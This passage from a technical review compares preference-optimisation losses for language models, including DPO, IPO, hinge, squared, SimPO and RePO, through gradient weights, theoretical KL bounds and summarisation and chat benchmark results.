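When z is far from zero, a pair's gradient weight, −f′(z), is a better guide. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026), which studies ranking positive items above negative ones, gives this weight for each loss here except Savage.

| Loss | Weight at z = −3 | At z = 0 | At z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Savage | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
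| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Squared | 8 | 2 | −4 |

At z = 3, the sigmoid, exponential and Savage losses still push the two responses apart slightly, while the hinge and truncated quadratic losses no longer do. The squared loss has a negative weight there, so it pulls the responses back together. This restrains the policy strongly, but because the squared loss is 4 at both z = 3 and z = −1, a pair that the policy orders correctly and very confidently is penalized as much as one in the wrong order.

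The left-hand column matters when labels are wrong. One mislabelled pair can dominate an update under the exponential loss but has almost no effect under the Savage loss.

Even for the sigmoid, β affects how far a real run moves from the reference. The weight falls to 0.05 at z = 3, where ρ is 30 nats if β is 0.1, 3 nats if β is 1 and 0.3 nats if β is 10. A run of fixed length therefore usually ends closer to the reference when β is larger.

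### The three-action bandit

The difference in tails becomes clear in a long enough run. Azar and colleagues trained policies on a bandit problem, where the policy chooses among three actions, a, b and c, with no prompt. The reference policy is uniform, and the data contain one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. They trained three logits for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated each run ten times.

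DPO learned to always choose *a* at every value of τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform policy as τ increased. Tang and colleagues reran the problem with all six losses at β = 1. The policy converged to *a* with the sigmoid, exponential and Savage losses, but not with the other three.

The end points for β = 1 can be worked out by hand:

| Loss | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
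| Sigmoid, in the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The hinge loss reaches zero on all three pairs once a is 1 nat above b and b is 1 nat above c, even though a is then 2 nats above c. The squared loss would be zero only if all three gaps were exactly 1 nat, which is impossible because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. Its minimum is at gaps of ⅔ nat between a and b, ⅔ between b and c, and 1⅓ between a and c.

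When there are only two actions and the first always wins, the best policy under IPO chooses the first with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 for τ = 10, 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.993 for τ = 0.1. Under DPO, the probability is 1 for all three values of τ.

Azar and colleagues trace this to the reward that each method implicitly maximises. DPO's reward is the log-odds of winning, which rises by 0.41 when the chance of winning goes from 50% to 60%, and by 2.3 when it goes from 99% to 99.9%. As the chance of winning approaches 100%, the log-odds grow without limit, so they can outweigh a KL penalty of any strength. IPO's reward is the chance of winning, which can't exceed 1.

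They report a mirror image of this result, in which DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero. This case is more relevant to language models, because if every response appears in only one pair, half of all responses never win. (The dataset printed for this demonstration has no pair containing the third action. Neither loss would then move that action's logit, so the list probably omits a comparison.)

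Tang and colleagues reply that preferences between real responses are almost never deterministic, and that the sigmoid behaves reasonably well in practice. The first point is true of raters, but most datasets have only one label per pair, which makes each recorded preference deterministic. The sigmoid more likely works in practice because training is short and similar pairs have conflicting labels.

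### A penalty on the dataset is not a KL penalty

The penalty in the Taylor expansion is an average of ρ² over pairs in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of ½ρ² averaged over pairs drawn from the current policy, with the sampling held fixed. The gradients of the two penalties would therefore point in the same direction if the dataset always consisted of the policy's latest outputs.

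With a fixed dataset, the dataset penalty can be 0 even when the policy's KL divergence from the reference is large. Suppose the reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data compare only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 keeps the first two equally likely, so ρ is 0 and the dataset penalty is 0. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.76 nats, because most of its probability has moved to the third response, which the data don't compare.

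Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that IPO has this problem. If the data miss a response that the reference can produce, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Their proof of a unique solution assumes that the data cover every such response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real data almost always leave the policy underdetermined in this way, so regularisation fails in both IPO and DPO. The squared loss limits the gap between the two responses in a pair, but not how much probability both can lose.

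*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports such a shift during DPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing while the preferred ones became less likely than under the reference. Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to the loss, one pulling the preferred response's log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β) and the other pulling the rejected response's towards −1/(2β). These terms would penalise the policy in the example above, where both responses lost probability.

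Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the two penalties decrease together either. Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which the reference is a mixture of three bell curves and the policy is the same mixture shifted by c. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the dataset penalty also has local minima far from there. Gradient descent could stop at one of these minima while the KL divergence is still large. However, preference training starts at the reference, the only place where the two penalties are sure to agree.

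They then tracked both quantities while training T5 models on OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries. With a large β, the dataset penalty stayed small and the KL divergence rose and fell with it, but with a small β, the penalty grew quickly and became a poor predictor of the KL divergence. Where the two moved together, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. Both grew about a hundredfold, so Tang and colleagues' description of the KL divergence as varying more drastically, by an order of magnitude, is right in absolute terms but not in proportion. The pattern was much the same for all six losses, though the KL divergence varied slightly more with the sigmoid loss.

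### Sweeping β on summaries

For their main experiment, Tang and colleagues adapted the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human comparisons to judge which of two summaries is better, then used it both to relabel the training pairs and to evaluate the policy's summaries. Because the same model did both, any decline in quality must come from how the policy generalises from a fixed set of pairs.

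For each loss, they swept β over several orders of magnitude and trained for 20,000 steps at two learning rates, testing a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The gold model compared the policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent, which they had trained against the gold model using the online version of IPO from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). The policies were small T5 models. The appendix gives their size as 700 million parameters in one place and 110 million in another.

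With all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. This over-optimisation occurred even though the loss included the reference policy and the labels all agreed with the gold model. The win rates peaked at similar heights and at similar KL divergences.

For each loss, the checkpoints from different values of β formed a single curve of win rate against KL divergence. A policy could reach the same point on the curve with a small β and few steps or a larger β and more steps. Extreme values of β still did badly. With the sigmoid loss, the policy soon passed its peak win rate at β = 0.01, and at β = 100 it stayed so close to its starting point that it had trouble reaching the peak.

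The losses differed in the value of β that worked best. To estimate the best achievable result, Tang and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the win rates at each β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked at a β of about 1, and the others mostly at about 10. At large values of β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses had the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy, followed by the hinge loss, while the sigmoid, exponential and Savage losses had the highest.

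This order fits the tails of the losses better than it fits the Taylor expansion. The expansion gives the exponential loss the same strength as the squared loss, yet the exponential needed about ten times the β. It also predicts only a twofold difference between the sigmoid and the squared loss. The tails explain why the exponential behaved like the sigmoid, but they don't fully explain the hinge. Its gradient becomes zero at the same point as the truncated quadratic's, yet it did best at a higher β.

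At small values of β, all six losses produced similar KL divergences. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between the dataset penalty and the KL divergence far from the reference. A simpler reason may be that every loss in the family is close to a straight line near z = 0, so their shapes make little difference until z gets some way from zero. When β is 0.01, a pair has to move 100 nats before z reaches 1.

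The peak win rates were similar, but the test could easily have missed a real advantage of two or three points for one loss shape. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points around 50%, although the pattern across many checkpoints is more reliable than the result from any single one. The exponential loss peaked slightly higher than the rest, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is significant. The prompts also came from the training set, so the results are weak evidence about performance on new posts.

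A second experiment used the original human labels, with PaLM 2 as the judge and 2,000 summaries for evaluation. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1 and reached similar peaks against the SFT model. When compared directly with each other at β = 0.1, they again performed about equally. The best β for the sigmoid loss was at least ten times smaller than in the first experiment. A β that works well with one set of labels and one judge may work poorly with another, even when the loss stays the same.

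### Later comparisons and a hinge for small models

Gorbatovski et al. (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, repeated part of this comparison on newer models. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method and compared the best results. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries, GPT-4o preferred DPO's output 91.2% of the time and IPO's 91.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, DPO scored 19.0 and IPO 19.1 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with intervals of nearly ±2. They did not test a hinge loss, but the result extends the tie between sigmoid and squared losses to models about ten times larger.

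Results for the 8-billion-parameter model did depend on whether the loss uses the difference between two responses, as every GPO loss does, or scores each response separately. All four pairwise methods tested beat the four that score responses separately.

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It presents DiscoPOP, a loss that blends the sigmoid and exponential losses and shifts towards the exponential as ρ grows. The paper reports that DiscoPOP outperformed existing losses and did consistently well on held-out tasks.

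A claim for the hinge comes from Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*. They began with APO-zero, a loss that scores each response separately, using a sigmoid to raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one relative to the reference. Their version, APO-hinge-zero, uses a hinge for each response instead:

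max(0, 1 − β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)]) + max(0, 1 + β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

With β = 0.1, the gradient on a response becomes zero once its log-likelihood has moved 10 nats in the right direction. The model trained was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion parameters. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
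|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.92 | 16.39 |
| DPO | 34.41 | 15.02 |
| DPO with hinge | 34.60 | 16.37 |
| APO-zero | 34.02 | 15.68 |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.02 | 17.07 |

The hinge added 2.0 points to APO-zero's win rate and 1.4 points to its length-controlled win rate. The standard deviation of each score is about 1.7 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from noise. APO-hinge-zero's length-controlled win rate is only 0.7 points higher than that of the model before preference training. Yao and colleagues also say they did very little tuning, which matters a great deal if the best β depends on the shape of the loss.

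They observed that at β = 0.1 the log-likelihood ratios rarely reached the margin, even late in training, so the hinge seldom dropped any pairs. This contradicts their view that the hinge helps by dropping easy pairs, many of which favour the longer answer, and leaving the model to learn from harder ones. Below the margin, the two terms of APO-hinge-zero add up to 2 − βρ, which has the same gradient as the ordinary hinge on the pair. DPO with hinge and APO-hinge-zero would then have trained in almost the same way at equal β, and the 1.4-point gap between their win rates would be mostly noise.

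On this evidence, the shape of the loss mainly determines how strongly a given β restrains the policy, and has little effect on the best quality the policy can reach. A better result at one shared β therefore doesn't show that a shape is better overall. This helps explain the small gaps between hinge-norm and sigmoid-norm in RSO. At RSO's small scale, the sigmoid's weight only about halves over the 20 nats in which the hinge has a nonzero gradient, so the two losses behave similarly there. The six-point gap between RSO's two hinge losses needs a different explanation, because they differ only in whether they include the reference policy.

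## A theoretical bound and a summarisation test of loss shape and normalisation

Tang and colleagues varied the shape of the loss but always kept the reference policy. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) also tested losses without it. They prove a bound on how far a trained policy can end up from a benchmark policy, and they trained summarisation models with two loss shapes, each with and without the reference. One of these four combinations is the sigmoid loss on raw likelihoods, which was missing from RSO. "Offline" in the title means training uses a fixed set of pairs and never draws new responses from the policy.

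### A loss, a base policy and a set of allowed policies

The paper describes each training method by three choices:

- a loss function ℓ
- a base policy μ, whose likelihoods divide those of the trained policy
- a set Π of policies that training can reach

The loss on a pair is ℓ(z) with z = γ(u − u_μ), where u_μ is the base policy's log-likelihood for the preferred response minus its log-likelihood for the other. Setting μ = π_ref gives the reference-normalised losses, and μ = 1 gives the reference-free ones.

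The base policy μ doesn't have to be a proper probability distribution. Park and colleagues' length-controlled version of DPO fits the framework if μ is the reference likelihood times an exponential function of length. Π contains the constraints, including the cross-entropy term of SLiC-HF and the limit early stopping puts on how far the weights can move. Agarwal and colleagues list SLiC-HF with μ = 1, as in the original paper.

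### The benchmark policy

A policy with a low loss can still produce poor text. Without a reference, it could order every pair correctly by tiny margins and still produce the worst response almost as often as the best. The theorem therefore bounds the distance from a benchmark π*, the policy in Π that minimises the expected loss on every pair separately, given the proportion of raters who prefer each response. It assumes that such a policy exists, which is called realisability.

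With the sigmoid loss and Bradley-Terry preferences, the benchmark policy is π* ∝ μ exp(r/γ), where r is the reward that generates the preference labels. When μ = π_ref, this is DPO's optimal policy.

The squared loss, (z − 1)², needs a different model of raters. If a share p of raters prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest at z = 2p − 1. For three responses A, B and C, the value of z for C over A must equal the sum of the values for B over A and C over B. If 90% of raters prefer B to A and 90% prefer C to B, 130% would have to prefer C to A, so no benchmark exists. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this linear model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

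The benchmark is also weaker than a natural ideal for arbitrary preferences, which is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Earlier work shows that minimising losses of this kind can't achieve that ideal in general.

### From excess loss to distance

The main theorem says that

E[KL(π* ‖ π)] ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^A/2) · (Cε/c)

The average on the left is over prompts. The quantities on the right are:

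- ε, the excess loss: how far the trained policy's expected loss is above the benchmark's
- c, the curvature: a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends
- C, the coverage constant: how much larger the policy's squared errors can be on responses from π* than on responses in the data
- A, a cap on the log-likelihoods and their differences, in nats

Coverage is good when C is small. If no response is more than ten times as likely under π* as in the data, C is at most 10.

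The proof goes from loss to distance in four steps. Let Δ(y) be the error in the policy's log-likelihood for a response y, log π(y) − log π*(y), minus the average of that error over the data.

1. Near its minimum, a loss with curvature c rises by at least c/2 times the square of the error. An excess loss of ε therefore limits the mean squared error in log-likelihood differences to 2ε/c.
2. The two responses in a pair are independent draws, so the mean square of Δ for single responses is half as large, at most ε/c.
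3. Coverage converts this into a limit on responses drawn from π*, where the mean square of Δ is at most Cε/c.
4. Because both policies' probabilities sum to one, the KL divergence equals log E[e^Δ] − E[Δ], with averages over π*. Since Δ is at most A, e^Δ is at most 1 + Δ + (e^A/2)Δ².

Agarwal and colleagues bound the two parts of the last formula separately, which produces the square roots. If the parts are bounded together, the averages of Δ cancel and the KL divergence is at most (e^A/2) · (Cε/c), which is only the theorem's last term.

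With ε = 0.01, C = 10, A = 1 and a squared loss with γ = 1 (so c = 2), the simplified bound is 0.07 nats. A curvature of 0.045, which the sigmoid has at z = 3, would raise it to 3.0 nats. Doubling C has the same effect as halving c, so better data can make up for a flatter loss.

### Curvature of the three losses

The curvature is the second derivative of the loss. In units of z, it is:

| Loss | At z = 0 | At z = 3 | At z = 7.3 |
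|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.0007 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the theorem, which measures errors in nats, these numbers have to be multiplied by γ².

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it's ideal for the bound. The sigmoid loss's curvature falls exponentially as z grows. At its optimum for a pair, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.20 if 73% of raters agree and 0.01 if 99% do. Disagreement among raters therefore keeps the sigmoid loss curved at its optimum, but this doesn't happen when each pair has only one label.

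The hinge loss is linear on both sides of its corner, so c is zero and the right-hand side of the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for SLiC-HF, even though the framework includes it.

But the lack of curvature doesn't make the hinge a worse loss. With mixed labels, the expected loss rises on both sides of the corner, which keeps the policy close to it. If 73% of raters prefer a response, an error of 0.1 in z raises the expected hinge loss by 0.027 above the corner and 0.046 below it, whereas the squared loss rises by only 0.01. The more serious obstacle is realisability, because three responses can't all be one unit apart. When every label on a pair agrees, all margins beyond the corner have zero loss, so the hinge has no unique optimum from which to measure the distance in the theorem.

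### Where the base policy enters

The base policy does not appear in the bound, but it affects the result through the benchmark. The theorem bounds each trained policy's distance from its own benchmark, so a reference-free policy could be very close to a poor benchmark. The argument for keeping the reference therefore has to rest on something other than this bound.

Part of that case is that the reference-free benchmark is a bad target, since for text it is close to random strings. It is also hard to reach, because a network that starts at the SFT model and trains briefly can represent a mild adjustment of that model but not a nearly uniform distribution over strings. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues relax realisability by letting the best policy in Π miss the per-pair optimum by some amount, which adds to ε. More data can't reduce this amount, and it is likely to be larger without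 the reference.

SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term does not resolve the problem. Using it amounts to assuming that the benchmark policy π* is close to the reference policy, which is usually false when μ = 1.

Dropping the reference also worsens coverage. In the earlier example with a rare, overrated response, suppose the pairs come from the reference policy, which gives that response a probability of 0.001. The optimum with the reference makes the response 3.6 times as likely as it is in the data, while the optimum without the reference makes it 665 times as likely. These ratios are upper limits on C, so the guarantee could be almost 200 times weaker without the reference.

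### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on Reddit TL;DR and then trained it on the human comparisons, as in RSO's "direct" runs. They used the sigmoid and squared losses, each with μ = π_ref and with μ = 1. They trained for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs, about ten passes over a dataset the size of SLiC-HF's. For each variant, they tried scales of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The sigmoid loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss showed no significant difference between scales, and they report its results at 0.5.

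Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared summaries from regular checkpoints with those of the initial policy. Its prompt described an expert rater who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so a policy whose summaries grew longer would also lose because of their length. The paper does not report summary lengths.

With the sigmoid loss, the preference for the trained policy peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, both with and without the reference. With the squared loss, it rose at a similar rate and then stayed stable. The paper plots these results as curves, without a table of win rates.

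Keeping the reference helped consistently only under the squared loss. Under the sigmoid loss, DPO and its reference-free variant did equally well against the initial policy. In a direct comparison, Gemini slightly preferred the reference-free variant at the early checkpoints, which were the ones worth keeping. It strongly preferred DPO after about 5,000 steps, but by then both were producing bad summaries. The paper's claim that dropping the reference causes a "small, but consistent deterioration" therefore fits the squared loss but not the sigmoid.

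The squared loss needs a reference for a reason that doesn't apply to the hinge and sigmoid losses. Suppose the SFT model already makes the preferred response 12 nats likelier than the other. At γ = 0.5 the target margin is 2 nats, so the normalised loss is minimised at u = 14 and the reference-free loss at u = 2. The reference-free loss would therefore remove 10 nats of a correct preference. The hinge and sigmoid losses never narrow the gap in a correctly labelled pair like this, so the result is weak evidence about how dropping the reference affects them.

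Training also included a KL penalty towards the reference with a weight of 0.005. The paper states this for the experiments in general, so the runs with μ = 1 were apparently not entirely reference-free. The penalty was weak, since a divergence of 20 nats would add only 0.1 to the loss, and DPO's loss starts at 0.69. Still, it could have hidden some of the damage from removing the reference.

### Growing margins and collapsing quality

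The log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses both fell during training, slightly with the squared loss and steeply with the sigmoid. The rejected responses fell faster, so the sigmoid's margin kept growing. On the last batch, the averages were:

| Loss | Base policy | Average of u − u_μ (nats) | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Reference | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Sigmoid | None | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
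| Squared | Reference | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | None | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The paper computes the curvatures in units of z. Per nat, the curvature of the sigmoid loss is about 0.0000066 and that of the squared loss is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, which is roughly 75,000 times larger.

The squared-loss margins don't quite fit that scale. A batch with an average margin of 4.7 nats would have a loss of at least 1.8, which is higher than the normalised loss's starting value of 1. The averages may be of absolute differences, or they may come from a run with a smaller scale.

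The sigmoid margins are far larger than the labels justify. At γ = 0.1, a difference of 73 nats implies that the preferred response would win 99.9% of comparisons. If each pair were labelled repeatedly by raters who agree 73% of the time, the optimum would be about 10 nats. The peak at 2,000 steps came after roughly one pass over the data, so the later decline may have occurred because the model memorised the labels. But the learning rate reached its full value at the same step, and either could have started the collapse.

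This pattern resembles reward hacking in the broad sense, because the implicit reward margin kept rising while judged quality fell. Over-optimisation describes the sigmoid runs well. However, the experiment measured the margin on the training pairs, not on the policy's own summaries, and had no separate reward model like RSO's. The collapse also happened with the reference policy in the loss, so removing it did not cause the collapse.

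The smaller drop in quality under the squared loss looks like an ordinary case of a worse policy, because no learned score rose as quality fell. The margin is slightly higher without the reference, but the two margins are not comparable because only one includes the reference likelihoods.

The squared loss's advantage over the sigmoid may be mostly stability. Tang et al. and Gorbatovski et al. compared tuned or well-chosen runs and found that the two loss shapes performed about equally well. Stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would have avoided most of the collapse, but the stopping point mattered much less with the squared loss.

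### How far the bound reaches

The theorem assumes that every log-likelihood lies between −A/4 and A/4. A summary with a log-likelihood of −50 requires A to be at least 200, which makes e^A at least about 10^87. No realistic excess loss is small enough to make the bound informative. The proof needs only a cap on how far the policy's log-likelihood for a response can exceed that of π*. This cap could be much smaller than A, but a gap of 10 nats would still contribute a factor of 22,000. The margins kept growing in the sigmoid runs, so those runs gave no evidence of a fixed cap.

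Agarwal and colleagues say the results confirm their theory, because the sigmoid runs combined large margins with low curvature. But an upper bound can't predict a failure, because a loose bound allows a bad policy without implying one.

The experiment can't separate the curvature and margin explanations, because the squared loss has both constant curvature and a finite target. A hinge run would have been the most useful test. The hinge should do worse than the sigmoid if the curvature explanation is right, but better if the margin explanation is right, because its gradient becomes zero at a finite target, as in the three-action bandit.

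The bound also leaves out SimPO's length normalisation. The proof requires the score to be the log-probability of a response, which it no longer is once the log-likelihood is divided by the number of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues considered moving the normalisation into the definition of the reward, but this would also change the set of policies. The omission matters because length normalisation removes much of the pressure that raw likelihoods create.

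### A lower bound from coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on error that holds for any choice of loss, in the case of a single prompt with d possible responses. A method must estimate the target policy π* from n pairs of responses sampled from a base policy, with labels that follow Bradley-Terry. In the worst case, its expected KL(π* ‖ π) is at least a constant times the smaller of C/n and 1/d². The coverage constant C is defined slightly differently from the one above, but it also measures how well the sampled responses represent the target.

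C can grow as e^R, where R limits how far the target is from the base policy in log-probability terms. The proof uses a base policy that strongly favours one response and nearly uniform targets. With R = 10 and d = 10, the base policy makes one response 22,000 times as likely as each of the other nine, so only about 9 pairs in 100,000 contain any given rare response. Reducing the error to 0.01 nats then takes on the order of 2 million pairs, ignoring constant factors.

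The result holds for every method that learns only from such pairs, whatever the shape of its loss and whether or not it uses the reference policy. If another model generated the responses, the coverage of that model's data replaces the base policy's coverage.

A reference policy can still help by setting an easier target. With a large β, the target stays close to the SFT model, so R is small and samples from that model cover the target well. With a reference-free loss and modest rewards, the target is a nearly uniform policy, which is the hard case in the proof when the data come from a sharply peaked model. For a given target, though, dropping the reference need not require more data. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier upper bound for a version of DPO without the base policy, and it matches their lower bound when the target is nearly uniform.

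Their analysis of DPO also yields a curvature factor of e^(2γR), which they set aside by assuming that rewards stay bounded. The sigmoid's flatness partly reflects the data, because distinguishing a 99% preference from a 99.9% one takes many labels under any loss.

RSO's sampling addresses coverage directly. If its pairs came exactly from π*, the constant in the bound by Agarwal and colleagues would be 1. This may help explain why, in RSO's TL;DR results, the gap between the two hinge losses was smaller with sampled pairs, though it doesn't explain why the gap stayed large on dialogue.

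Fresh samples help more if training repeats the sampling. Kim and colleagues analyse a form of DPO that draws each new batch of pairs from the latest policy and gets new labels for them. As the policy approaches the target, its samples cover the target better. To reduce the error in the policy's parameters to 0.1 with R = 10 and C = 22,000, their formulas give about 2 million pairs for a fixed dataset and about 100,000 for repeated sampling, again without constants. The first batch still has to contain at least on the order of C pairs, so repeated sampling still requires a large first batch when the starting policy almost never produces the responses it needs to learn about.

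## SimPO and RePO: losses without a reference policy that scored well

The proof by Agarwal and colleagues doesn't cover losses that divide a response's log-likelihood by its length. Two such losses, SimPO and RePO, have no reference policy and have scored higher than DPO on chat benchmarks. SimPO uses a sigmoid loss, while RePO uses a hinge loss and so combines the two features that the RSO paper linked to reward hacking.

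### The case against the reference policy

The simplest argument for dropping the reference policy is that training takes less memory and time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or one to two bytes per parameter. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen found that training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with SimPO used about 10% less peak GPU memory and 20% less run time than with DPO. They note that DPO could use as little memory if its code ran the reference model separately. But SimPO has two settings to tune, while DPO has one. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a full search takes 27 hours for SimPO (18 runs of 1.5 hours) and 6 hours for DPO (three runs of 2 hours).

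A second argument is that DPO raises the ratio π/π_ref, but the model generates text from π alone. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO policy ranked correctly by implicit reward, the preferred response had the lower average log-likelihood per token. They propose optimizing that average directly because it is close to what guides generation. The match is only approximate, because beam search often ranks candidates by average log-likelihood, but ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, and the probability of drawing a whole response depends on the sum of its token log-likelihoods.

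The third argument is that a poor reference holds the policy back. At DPO's optimum, a good answer that the SFT model almost never writes stays rare unless its reward is high or β is low. Jang and colleagues replace the SFT model with a "winning policy", π_win, the unknown distribution that produced the preferred responses. They also subtract β log π_lose from the reward, where π_lose is the distribution behind the rejected responses. The objective is then

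maximise E[r − β log π_lose] − β KL(π ‖ π_win)

and its solution is π ∝ (π_win/π_lose) · exp(r/β). A classifier trained to tell preferred responses from rejected ones estimates the ratio. If it gives a response probability d of being a preferred one, the ratio is d/(1 − d). The resulting loss is DPO's with this ratio in place of π_ref, so IRPO drops the SFT model but keeps a separate margin for each pair.

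This ratio probably does not anchor the policy to anything. Suppose one model writes both responses in every pair and the label depends on their rewards. The chance that a text appears as a winner is proportional to the model's probability of writing it times its chance of winning. For losers, the second factor is its chance of losing. Dividing the two cancels the model's probability and leaves the odds of winning. The target then contains no preference for text that a language model would plausibly write, just like the target of a reference-free loss. The KL term pulls the policy towards π_win, but the subtracted term removes most of that pull.

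The results only partly support the argument about poor references. Mistral-Base was the weakest starting model that Jang and colleagues used. On it, their length-normalised version scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 15.1 for DPO and 21.8 for SimPO. Its lead over DPO was larger on a much stronger Llama 3 model, where it scored 52.3 and DPO scored 46.6, even though a poor reference should matter more for the weaker model.

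Gorbatovski and colleagues tested more directly whether a poor reference puts DPO at a disadvantage to SimPO. They trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of a dataset of 207,865 conversations, then applied each preference loss to each model. Even with only 1–5% of the data, DPO and IPO, which use the reference, did better than SimPO. The likely reason is the low β, 0.003, that had worked best for DPO in their earlier search on this model. With β that low, the reference barely restrains the policy, so lowering β may solve the problem of a poor reference as well as dropping the reference would.

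### SimPO's loss

SimPO applies the sigmoid loss to the difference in average log-likelihood per token. Write

m = log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The loss for one pair is

log(1 + exp(−γ(m − δ)))

The scale γ is usually 2 to 2.5, and the recommended margins correspond to a δ between 0.2 and 0.75 nats per token. At δ = 0.5, SimPO's target is for the preferred response's tokens to be on average (geometric mean) 1.65 times as probable as the other response's. For two responses of 300 tokens each, this is a difference of 150 nats in total log-likelihood, compared with 20 in RSO.

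Averaging removes the penalty that summed log-likelihoods place on long text, so a longer preferred response no longer needs extra probability to make up for its length. But predictable padding can now improve a response's score. If a response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, gains 20 more that each have probability 0.9, its average log-probability rises from −0.69 to −0.40.

In practice, the loophole seems to matter less than the problem that averaging fixes. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood under the trained policy. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging, close to the SFT model's. Subtracting the reference policy's log-likelihoods in DPO also cancels some of the effect of length.

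They also removed averaging and the margin one at a time. In the "Base" setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback's pairs, which other models had written. In the "Instruct" setting, they started from a released chat model, sampled five responses per prompt from it, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the pair. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

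| Policy | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with δ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without averaging, the reference-free sigmoid loss fell well below DPO, and its outputs became long and repetitive. An unsuitable scale may explain part of the drop. If the scale stayed at its per-token value, summing also multiplied the number inside the sigmoid by the length of the response. But the Yale-led study tuned the scale for summed likelihoods and still found the reference-free sigmoid loss behind DPO, with outputs twice as long. Together, these results are good evidence that a raw-likelihood loss needs some correction for length, from either averaging or a reference.

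### Drift from the starting model

SimPO does not penalise distance from the starting model, yet Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects, and the robustness of large models to further training. A larger scale reduced the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, and more strongly for DPO. On Mistral-Base, a smaller scale gave better AlpacaEval scores despite the larger divergence. On some stronger models, such as Llama-3-Instruct, a large scale worked better.

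Meng and colleagues measured the divergence on the preferred responses of held-out pairs, so the figure is weak evidence about text that the policy has started to write but that isn't in the dataset. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they acknowledge that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the policy reaches a low loss but writes degenerate text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly warns practitioners that the margin and the averaging only partly replace the reference policy, and that aggressive training can make SimPO less stable than DPO.

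One experiment in *SimPO* shows a mild form of the problem. As δ increased, the policy's own score picked the preferred response in a growing share of held-out pairs, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose at first and then fell. After that peak, the policy ranked other models' responses more accurately while its own responses got worse. The average log-likelihood of preferred responses also fell as δ grew, so the margins widened while both preferred and rejected responses became less likely.

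### From SimPO to RePO

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replaced SimPO's sigmoid with a hinge on the same per-token margin:

max(0, δ − m)

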